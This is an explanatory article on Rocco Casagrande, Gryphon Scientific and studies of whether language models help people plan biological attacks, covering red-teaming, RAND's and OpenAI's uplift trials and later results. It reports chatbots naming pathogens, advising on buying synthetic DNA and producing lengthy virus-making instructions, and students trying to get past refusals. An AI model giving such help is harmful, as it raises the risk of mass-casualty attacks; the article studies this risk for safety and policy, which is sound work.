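# Rocco Casagrande and Gryphon Scientific on whether AI helps people misuse biology

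## Who Casagrande and Gryphon Scientific are, and what uplift means

Rocco Casagrande is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector who founded Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland. The firm advised governments on biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) and biosecurity (preventing the theft and deliberate misuse of dangerous biology). In February 2023 it began working for developers of language models (AI systems, such as Claude and GPT-4, that are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in writing). The developers wanted to know whether their models could help somebody misuse biology. Casagrande came to think that the models could already give an attacker useful knowledge and would soon give more, and he told US officials so. Sceptics doubt that this knowledge adds much to what a search engine finds. Much of the disagreement is about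 uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a language model than similar people do without it.

### Casagrande and Gryphon before AI

Casagrande studied chemistry and biology at Cornell and earned a doctorate in biology from MIT in 2001. At Surface Logix, a Boston biotechnology firm, he led a team that built and tested real-time detectors for biological agents, according to the VideoLectures biography *Rocco Casagrande*. From December 2002 to March 2003, he ran the biological analysis laboratory of the UN commission searching Iraq for banned weapons and took part in more than 50 inspections.

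He described that work in a talk at MIT in March 2003, which MIT News reported in *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says*. Much of it concerned ordinary equipment with two possible uses. At a brewery, the inspectors wanted to know whether the place really made beer and whether it could take part in a weapons programme. He said that proving Iraq had no weapons was like disproving the existence of unicorns, which is easy to do in one room but much harder in California.

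Gryphon had been working since 2005, mostly for government. Deloitte, the consulting firm that later bought the business, lists the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the State Department and the funder Open Philanthropy among Gryphon's clients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Gryphon's staff screened nearly 200,000 publication titles for evidence on workplace safety. For Open Philanthropy, they estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens happens in the private sector, where there is less oversight.

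Gryphon's best-known government study concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, to understand the disease and prepare vaccines and drugs. In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, recommended how to design an independent assessment of the risks and benefits, and Gryphon carried out the assessment, according to the board's minutes (NSABB, 2016). Gryphon won the $1.1 million contract in March 2015, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon Scientific's draft, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2015), came out that December and ran to 1,001 pages.

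Casagrande (2016) summarised the assessment for the board the following month in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The analysts estimated the change in risk when a laboratory works with an altered virus instead of the natural strain. For accidents, they multiplied the probability that an infection occurs outside containment by the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and by the consequences if it does.

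Gryphon treated published information separately. It asked whether a result would be useful to someone who wanted to cause illness, and whether the method was already in print. If the method was in print, Gryphon counted the information risk as already realised, with none remaining. On that test, the influenza work carried little further information risk and the coronavirus work carried more. Gryphon also considered which actors were likely to have both the capability and the motivation to use what they read.

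This is close to the question people now ask about language models, except that under Gryphon's rule, a chatbot that only repeats what is in print would add no risk. Such a chatbot might still help a person who cannot find or follow the printed material get further. Casagrande's summary did take some account of skill by marking the published methods that still required training in molecular biology. In a 2019 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, Gryphon's researchers estimated that a new biotechnology can come within reach of many people with relatively little skill and money less than 4.5 years after its discovery, according to the summary in Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*.

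### From the first tests to the sale of the firm

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, approached Gryphon first. It wanted the firm to red-team its models: experts play an adversary and try to find out what harm the system could help someone do. That account comes from Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, which adds that the firm went on to design evaluations for several developers, run controlled experiments and help write biosecurity policies. The main dates are these:

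- February 2023: Gryphon begins working with developers of language models.
- April 2023: Casagrande briefs officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* supplies the month and places the meeting in a secure building next to the White House; Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the box of test tubes he brought with him.
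- July 2023: Anthropic publishes a short account of its biological red-teaming.
- 6 December 2023: Casagrande gives his written statement to a Senate forum on AI risk, at the invitation of Senator Chuck Schumer.
- 25 January 2024: the policy research organisation RAND announces its study of attack planning in a newsletter, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Gryphon had collaborated on the experiment.
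- 31 January 2024: OpenAI publishes a study of GPT-4 for which Gryphon's specialists wrote the tasks and the marking scheme.
- 29 April 2024: Deloitte announces that it has bought the business.

Deloitte (2024) said it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon Scientific, LLC, and that the firm's team would join its staff. The announcement gave no price. It described Casagrande as Gryphon's founder and executive chairman.

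The two studies of January 2024 are now old. RAND's study covered models available in summer 2023. Within about two years, RAND published a much more pessimistic assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users.

### Accurate knowledge, uplift and attack risk

People who argue about AI and biology often treat evidence for one of three claims as though it settled another. The claims are that a model can state dangerous knowledge accurately, that a person does better at a task with the model than with the internet, and that the chance of a real attack rises.

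A tester can show that a model states dangerous knowledge accurately with only the model, a set of questions and somebody who knows the answers. Asking each question many times helps, because a model's answers vary. Red-teaming produces this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts, who found that the best models of 2023 could sometimes produce accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level. The experts used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic runs on its public service, so a member of the public might have got less out of the models.

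In his Senate statement, Casagrande wrote that red-teaming alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable anyone, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library.

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a language model with people who don't. They recruit participants of similar ability and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use a language model as well as the internet, while the internet-only group may search the internet but not use a language model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and ideally the graders do not know who had which tools. If the group with the model scores higher, and the study is large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, the researchers have evidence of uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) made measuring improvement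 over existing resources one of its design principles, for much the same reason that Gryphon had compared altered viruses with natural ones.

A measurement of uplift applies only to the people and task tested. OpenAI recruited both biologists with doctorates and students, since a model might help one group and not the other. It noted that a model could widen access to information about known threats or help someone devise new ones, but tested only the first. A result for students looking up known methods doesn't show how much the same model would help a specialist attempting something original.

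It is even harder to establish that the chance of a real attack has risen, because experiments can't test much of what an attack depends on. Someone has to want to do harm, choose biology as the means, obtain what the plan requires, succeed in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle real biological material) and escape notice throughout. The evidence would have to include the intentions and past failures of real groups, as well as tests of what people can do in a lab.

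Experts disagree about how much knowledge matters among these obstacles. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the RAND study, cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attempt at a biological attack failed because its members did not understand the organism they were using. If ignorance was the obstacle, a knowledgeable assistant might remove it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, puts more weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and that is hard to pass on in writing. She told Semafor (*Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2023) that it matters especially in biology because the raw material is so fragile. An attacker may lack both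 kinds of knowledge, in which case a model that supplies the written kind removes only one obstacle.

The RAND study shows how easily the claims are confused. Mouton and colleagues asked teams to write attack plans, had experts score them, and found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. This result concerns uplift in planning. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed a stronger claim in the wording around the study's release, that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. He thought this might overstate the results, since the teams had only made plans. For the same reason, a finding that models improved the plans would not by itself have shown that attacks were more likely.

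### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 100 people attempt a task using only the internet, and 2 complete it. Another 100 people of similar ability attempt the same task using the internet and a language model, and 3 complete it.

The absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates, 3% minus 2%, or one percentage point. This means one additional success for every hundred people who try. The relative uplift is the ratio of the two rates, 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, which means the success rate has risen by 50%. From the same data, a newspaper could report that AI raises the success rate by half or that it makes no difference to 99 people in 100.

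Absolute uplift is usually more informative about attack risk, but estimating that risk also requires knowing how many people try. An uplift of one percentage point means 0.1 additional successes on average if ten people try, and ten if a thousand do. Later obstacles also change the figures. If only one in ten of those who complete the task could also do the laboratory work that follows, the success rates fall to 0.2% and 0.3%. The relative uplift is still 1.5, but the absolute uplift falls to a tenth of a percentage point. This assumes that people who succeeded with the model are as good at laboratory work as those who succeeded without it. They may well be worse, if the model helped them complete a step that they lacked the training to complete alone.

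The invented result could also be luck. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the probability of seeing one at least that large if there were no real effect (the p-value) is below 0.05. If the model made no difference and the five successes among 200 people fell at random between two equal groups, the group with the model would come out ahead half the time. By the usual formula, a study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real increase from 2% to 3%.

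The real studies were much smaller. OpenAI's had 100 participants, 50 experts and 50 students, so each comparison within a cohort was between two groups of 25. Participants received scores on a ten-point scale, which give more information than a pass or fail, but OpenAI still warned that its study could detect only very large effects. In a study like this, "not statistically significant" means that the data cannot rule out chance, which is weak evidence that the model gives no help. A significant result doesn't prove that the help is large enough to worry about either, since a big enough study can detect a trivial difference.

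Now suppose that the model in the example answers 90 out of 100 exam questions on the subject correctly. That score measures how often the model is right, but both measures of uplift come from the success rates of two groups of people, so neither the one percentage point nor the 1.5 can be worked out from it. A score of 90 would fit a study in which the success rate rose from 2% to 20% with the model. It would fit equally well with no rise, if the internet-only group found the same answers by searching, or if the participants with the model did not know what to ask it or lacked the laboratory practice to complete the task. A model with a lower score might even help more, if its users can recognise its mistakes. OpenAI gave this as a reason for testing with human participants, who can reword a question, correct an error and follow up on a partial answer.

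In December 2023, Casagrande told the Senate forum that a major shortcoming of the work so far was that nobody had run a comparison large enough to show rigorously how much a language model could help someone misuse biology.

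## Casagrande's case that language models could aid an attacker, and the objections

Without such a comparison, Casagrande's warning to the senators rested mainly on a red-team study that Gryphon had done for Anthropic earlier in 2023. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about what an attacker would need to know, from choosing a biological agent to using it as a weapon. They asked the models each question at least ten times.

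The models often made mistakes or invented facts. Even so, Casagrande reported that they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly every time. He thought experienced scientists could learn about the parts of an attack that their training hadn't covered, and people with less training could get help with the biology itself, including what to do when an experiment went wrong. A team member who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a virus capable of causing a pandemic found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at a postdoc's level.

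"At least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet, though. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. Gryphon's virologists could tell which answers were right, but a novice might not be able to.

Gryphon also tested how quickly the models were improving. Working with the developers, it used versions that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier, and asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The simulated older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk low, and that a year later models that could truly aid misuse might already be available.

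If Gryphon asked each question 10,000 times, it measured the accuracy on each one precisely, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But a dozen or so questions cover little of the subject. The Senate statement includes neither the questions nor the scores, so outsiders can't tell from it how large the improvement was.

Anthropic had published its own, more cautious account in July 2023. Anthropic didn't name Gryphon, but Semafor identified it as the firm behind the 150 hours of expert testing. Anthropic found that the models did not often produce expert-level knowledge in most of the areas studied, though they did in some. It thought models without safeguards (training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests) could speed up a person's efforts to misuse biology and make some tasks possible that the internet alone would not. It called both effects "likely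 small today" but growing, and worried that the danger could become real in two to three years, which would mean between July 2025 and July 2026.

Casagrande also thought the real danger was still to come. He told the senators he was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could already do, but urged them to act before the models could truly help someone cause great harm.

### The test tubes at the White House

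Two news organisations gave different accounts of where Casagrande got the box of test tubes he took to his White House briefing in April 2023.

In Bloomberg's 2024 account, which the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) quotes from in *Biological weapons from AI?*, the chatbot was Claude. Anthropic let Casagrande brief officials freely on his findings. To make his point, he asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, to buy the synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested. Claude had also offered tips on buying it. Casagrande then put the box together himself.

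The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for the instructions, filled the test tubes and packed the box. An unnamed colleague then took the box to the meeting.

In both accounts, a chatbot gave the instructions, Esvelt helped, and the tubes held only unassembled ingredients. Esvelt and Casagrande may have used both chatbots, but neither account mentions this. If the instructions came from ChatGPT, the demonstration did not result from Gryphon's tests of Claude.

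The blogger Chemjobber wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak and claimed that he could make the virus from that. This is unkind but mostly fair, since Bloomberg itself had noted that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. The box did show that a chatbot could name the right ingredients and that somebody could buy them. But the buyer was a well-known genetic engineer at a leading university, so his success is little evidence of how a stranger would have fared. Neither account mentions anyone trying to draw up the same list with a search engine.

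### The argument in four premises

Casagrande did not set his argument out formally, but the Senate statement depends on four premises:

1. Language models can supply accurate knowledge at every step of an attack.
2. Lack of knowledge is one of the things that hold attackers back.
3. A model supplies the missing knowledge better than a search engine does.
4. The models' errors will soon become much rarer.

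Gryphon's red-teaming directly tested the models' accuracy and gave some evidence about how fast errors were falling. It could not show what stops real attackers, or whether they would do just as well with a search engine. Most critics focused on those two gaps, and few were responding to Casagrande himself.

### Whether the knowledge is accurate

Later evidence mostly supports Casagrande. In 2026 scientists gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had discussed how to obtain, make and use biological weapons. The newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic".

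Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disputed how much this mattered, telling the newspaper that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. That distinction is reasonable, and it applies equally to the answers that Gryphon collected for Anthropic in 2023. The scientists had also chosen which conversations to share, so the collection shows what chatbots can produce but not how often they produce it.

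### Whether lack of knowledge holds attackers back

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the George Mason University researcher who stresses tacit knowledge, told Semafor that each stage of a weapons project needs different, highly trained experts, including specialists in the particular pathogen. She allowed that a model might one day replace some of their work, but not their hands-on skill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point on Twitter in November 2023. He wrote that a language model might save an attacker a little time compared with searching, but questioned whether the attacker would know how to do the hard laboratory work.

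Neither Ben Ouagrham-Gormley nor LeCun was responding to Gryphon's study. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was talking about a general habit of assuming that technologies develop in a straight line. DailyAI (2024) presented LeCun's post as criticism of a report that RAND had published the month before. Semafor printed a response from Casagrande, who said that the models were developing extremely fast and were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science, but this doesn't answer an objection about hands-on skill.

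In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) extended the objection to the whole field. They argued that to know whether a model raises the risk, researchers need a sound threat model (an account of how the model would lead to harm) and a reliable way to test it. They found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Most studies of language models looked only at access to information, usually an early stage of an attack, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking that information to the later stages. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They were criticizing published research and the policies that rely on it, but the criticism also applies to Casagrande's statement, since Gryphon's questions covered every stage of an attack, but only on paper.

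The scarcity of capable people can also be a reason to worry about AI. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, took this view at a Brookings Institution event in April 2025 (Brookings transcript, *Building Resilience*, 2025). He thought one reason nobody had carried out a successful large-scale biological attack was that few people could do it and terrorist groups struggled to recruit them. A tool that gave many more people the same abilities would weaken that protection. Nevo and Peppin's group agree that expertise is scarce but differ over how much of it a model can replace.

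Brent and McKelvey think it can replace a good deal. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and earlier efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these examples they worked out what makes a technical project succeed and which of those elements a model can describe in words. They then asked three models released in 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and based their warning about motivated users on that judgment.

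The Norwegian built his bomb in 2011, long before these chatbots existed. His success suggests that a determined person can learn a dangerous craft without expert training, but also that such a person may not need a language model. Explosives chemistry also involves no living material, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought tacit knowledge so important in biology because living material is fragile. Brent and McKelvey's evidence about the virus came from dialogues with the models, which can show that the instructions were good but not that a beginner could carry them out.

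The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) deals more directly with practical skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, released it about a week before the Brookings event, where Nevo described it. Professors based the questions on ones students often ask when they need help with practical virology. Nevo said the latest models did far better than experts, even when the experts answered only questions from their own subfield. The New York Times, evidently describing the same test, reported that ChatGPT had outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

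This is a difficulty for the view that words cannot convey laboratory skill. Some of what students learn from a supervisor is why an experiment failed, and a model can evidently give such advice. But the student still has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice. Nevo cautioned that the test was not identical to reality and that other barriers might remain, though he thought the reasons for confidence were shrinking.

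The laboratory objection is also less reassuring about trained virologists than about beginners, because virologists already have the skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and LeCun thought an attacker would lack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could manage the work, which he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He told The New York Times that he was more concerned about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that a major problem for such people is turning a virus into a weapon, which can be harder for them than making it. Casagrande made a similar point in 2023, when he said that models could help scientists with matters outside their training.

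### Whether a model is better than a search engine

Casagrande conceded that the only comparison he could offer the senators was RAND's experiment, which was still preliminary and involved few teams. He called for larger experiments, which he expected would also identify the kinds of information that would help an attacker most. Those findings could guide future controls.

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn had already complained about the lack of comparisons. The blogger checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that they read as calling for a ban on powerful open-source language models (which anyone can download and run). They found that none of the citations provided good evidence for such a ban. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest depended on a single experiment without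 a control group.

Peppin and colleagues found the same fault in an early study by Soice and colleagues, in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how somebody might plan an attack. The study had no internet-only group.

1a3orn was criticising the policy paper and wrote before Casagrande's Senate statement, but the complaint about unseen data also applies to Gryphon's study. Casagrande did disclose more about the method than Anthropic had, such as the number of questions and how often his team repeated them. He had an understandable reason to withhold the questions and their correct answers, since publishing them together could help an attacker. But readers can't check the results without them, and a policy that restricts what everyone may download needs better support than results taken on trust.

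Chemjobber thought that university libraries were probably a much larger source of useful information than ChatGPT. Even if that is true, a library is most useful to people who know what to look for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot in 2025, told The New York Times that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". One expert's experience can't establish that models regularly do this for people who know less than he does, but if they do, they offer something that a list of search results doesn't.

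The newspaper also reported a case that shows how hard this is to judge from real events. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting a toxin attack. A lead investigator said he had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that, according to public reports, he had sought information already available online. Both may be right, since his use of a chatbot would show that he wanted its help, but not whether it got him further than an ordinary search would have.

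### How fast the errors fall

The errors matter because, as Anthropic noted, a person often has to combine many accurate pieces of information to cause harm. Suppose a plan has ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model is right about each step 80% of the time. The chance that the model gets all ten right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 95% accuracy per step, that chance rises to about 60%, more than five times as high.

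The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the user catches none of them. Someone who noticed and corrected half of the weaker model's mistakes would have 90% accuracy per step and about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. An expert is far more likely to do this than a beginner, so the expert gains more from a flawed model. The same arithmetic can also favour safeguards. A filter that cut the rate of useful answers from 95% to 80% would lower the chance of getting a complete set from 60% to 11%, even though most individual answers still got through. In 2023, Anthropic similarly claimed that its filters made it harder to obtain the chain of expert-level answers needed for harm.

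Casagrande expected the errors to become less of a problem in the next generation of models, possibly as soon as 2024. Later reports support the direction of that forecast. By 2025, Brent and McKelvey had reported that models released in 2024 gave accurate guidance, and the best models were outscoring virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its next generation of models could significantly increase the risk and could enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents, according to Fortune (2025). However, this was OpenAI's forecast about its own products, and it had not shown that beginners could create such agents with them.

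That same month, however, Peppin and colleagues found that current language models posed no immediate risk. The studies they reviewed that compared language models with the internet had tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their finding about "current" models was already going out of date when they published it. Their call for better threat models is still valid.

Models still make mistakes. A scientist in the American Midwest told The New York Times that he had asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Google said its newest models would refuse the request. So even if Casagrande was right about the models' abilities, what an attacker can get from them also depends on how well the safeguards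 work.

### Casagrande's later statements

Casagrande's latest substantial public remarks on AI appear to be from the Brookings event on 30 April 2025, a year after Deloitte bought Gryphon. Speaking straight after Nevo had described the virology test, Casagrande said he agreed with "basically everything" Nevo had said. He did not revisit how models compare with search engines.

Much of his answer was about the benefits. He said that software that predicts whether a new protein will fold properly could spare a laboratory most of its failed experiments, and so remove many chances for an accident. He also said that as a weapons inspector in Iraq he would have badly wanted today's AI analysis of satellite images, which could have shown him where people had recently been digging.

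He thought the leading developers were spending heavily to prevent misuse, and he worried that they might lose out to a competitor that skipped the expense and released a model that was nearly as capable but much less safe. He wanted common standards, and he wanted the US government to buy only from companies that could prove their models were relatively safe. A speaker page on the website of the CES technology show, *Rocco Casagrande*, lists him for a Deloitte session on using AI for good in January 2026 but does not record what he said.

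## What controlled studies found, from RAND and OpenAI in 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, RAND published the full results of the experiment that Casagrande had cited to the senators.

### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton and colleagues formed teams of three, which they called cells, and asked each cell to play a group planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had a language model, each a different one. The 12 main cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. RAND did not name the two models, which dated from summer 2023 and had their safeguards in place.

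Gryphon helped design and run the exercise. It provided 18 of the 45 people who wrote plans (the 45 include three extra cells) and two of the eight adjudicators who marked the plans.

Four adjudicators scored each plan's biology from 1 to 9, and the other four scored its operations, meaning everything that wasn't science. RAND combined the two scores into a viability score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The lower figure makes sense because a well-organised attack still fails if its biology doesn't work.

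The table shows how the cells with a model scored compared with the internet-only cells.

| | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.50 (p = 0.68) | −1.00 (p = 0.22) | −0.75 (p = 0.37) |
| Operations | +0.88 (p = 0.14) | −0.25 (p = 0.56) | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |
| Viability | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.56 (p = 0.25) | −0.22 (p = 0.64) |

Overall, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on viability, a gap that chance could easily explain. None of the plans scored in the range that RAND called satisfactory.

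The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models may have made the plans considerably worse or moderately better. Mouton and colleagues said their sample could detect a difference of about 1.0, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take ten times as many cells. The required sample usually grows with the inverse square of the difference, so they would need closer to twenty times as many.

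Differences between the cells made small effects even harder to detect. One internet-only cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and scored poorly. Two of the three extra cells knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15, even though they had a model. The third, whose members were very experienced with language models, ranked first with 5.24. RAND reviewed the chat logs and attributed this cell's success in biology to careful reading of published research, not to the model. Its plan also did not go through the final round of adjudication, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

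Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. They relied on the chat logs as well as the scores, and found no answer that gave a cell a meaningful advantage over using the internet. But model A refused many detailed questions, so its results can't show how much it would have helped without its safeguards.

### Casagrande's preview of the result

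Casagrande had told the senators that, in preliminary results, teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" but showed no significant difference on the scientific side.

The published figures support him on the science but not on the operations. Cells with model A scored 0.88 points higher on operations (p = 0.14), and the gain for the two models together was 0.31 (p = 0.41). Mouton and colleagues thought model A's lead might be random variation. With two models and two kinds of score, the cells with a model had four chances to come out ahead and did so once. Neither the Senate statement nor RAND's report explains why the preview and the published result differ.

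### OpenAI's study and the dispute over its statistics

Gryphon had a larger part in OpenAI's study. It wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, trained the participants and handled the ethics review. A Gryphon virologist marked the answers without knowing who had used a model, and a second outside expert checked the marks. Casagrande is one of the study's 13 authors.

The 50 experts had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and the 50 students had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone attempted five tasks, one for each stage of an attack. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get past its refusals. The use of different versions may therefore explain part of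 any difference between the experts' and students' results.

With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on the ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that this might only reflect how much text a language model writes. Neither group worked noticeably faster. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

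OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which prevents most of the false alarms that come from running many tests. Suppose researchers compare accuracy on five tasks in two cohorts, which makes ten tests, and the model has no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need a p-value below 0.005. This also makes real effects harder to detect.

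In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction. Citing this, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction is for researchers who try many tests without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study was obviously testing whether people are more accurate with a language model. In his view, OpenAI had underreported, probably by accident, a result that should count as significant.

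OpenAI had some reason for the correction, since it ran separate tests for every measure, task and cohort. It also conceded much of the wider point, warning that standard methods guard against false positives when missing a real danger could do far more harm. But accuracy was one of five outcome measures, and OpenAI doesn't report choosing it as the main one before the results came in. Marcus asked for a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance, which would remove the need for a correction.

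Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8, against one of the 25 without it. If those five successes were split at random between the groups, the GPT-4 group would get four or more about one time in six. He also compared the GPT-4 group's lead on all five tasks to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain better biologists could lead on every one.

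Walsh was more concerned with the design of the two studies. He objected that a single score doesn't show why a plan fails, which could be the most useful thing to learn. OpenAI gave no credit for later steps to someone who missed an early one, so that person could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI reasoned that a real attempt would fail at that step too. That is sensible for judging danger, but it can hide partial gains in knowledge. Walsh also complained that RAND hadn't named its models, which makes its results hard to compare with anyone else's. His claim that OpenAI tested just one scenario seems mistaken, because each task involved a different agent and process.

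Both results fit Casagrande's view that 2023's models still made too many errors but the next generation would make far fewer. He also thought many of RAND's participants didn't know how to use a language model well. But someone who expected the models never to add much would have predicted the same results. Researchers had to repeat the comparison with newer models to decide between the two views.

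### Gains on paper since 2025

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and Deloitte, which by then owned Gryphon's business, graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it assessed.

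Participants with Claude scored much higher and made fewer critical errors. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list the ratio of scores as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic presented its results as an update to the 2023 finding, and better models probably explain part of the change. But RAND had tested teams using models with safeguards, so the models' abilities alone may not explain the change.

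A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The researchers reported that these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

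That figure is a ratio of odds. The internet-only novices were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 4.16 to 19, or about 18%, close to the just over 17% that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy with AI was therefore about three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, though the novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

Novices using AI models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices with only the internet. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so evidently many participants were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

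The gain disappeared on one set of long virology problems, where novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the key scientific paper, and they suspected that this removed the need to search for it. If so, the models helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

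Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, ran a larger trial and found no material uplift in biology. Their participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree. In the biology part, 49 people wrote an attack plan with an unreleased frontier model, and 90 wrote one using a search engine. Half of the search-engine group later revised their plans with the model.

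An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. A model that helped a great deal with new plans but little with revised ones would not meet this standard, so the result doesn't rule out smaller or less consistent gains. Participants also had only six hours to write a plan, far less than in Anthropic's trials.

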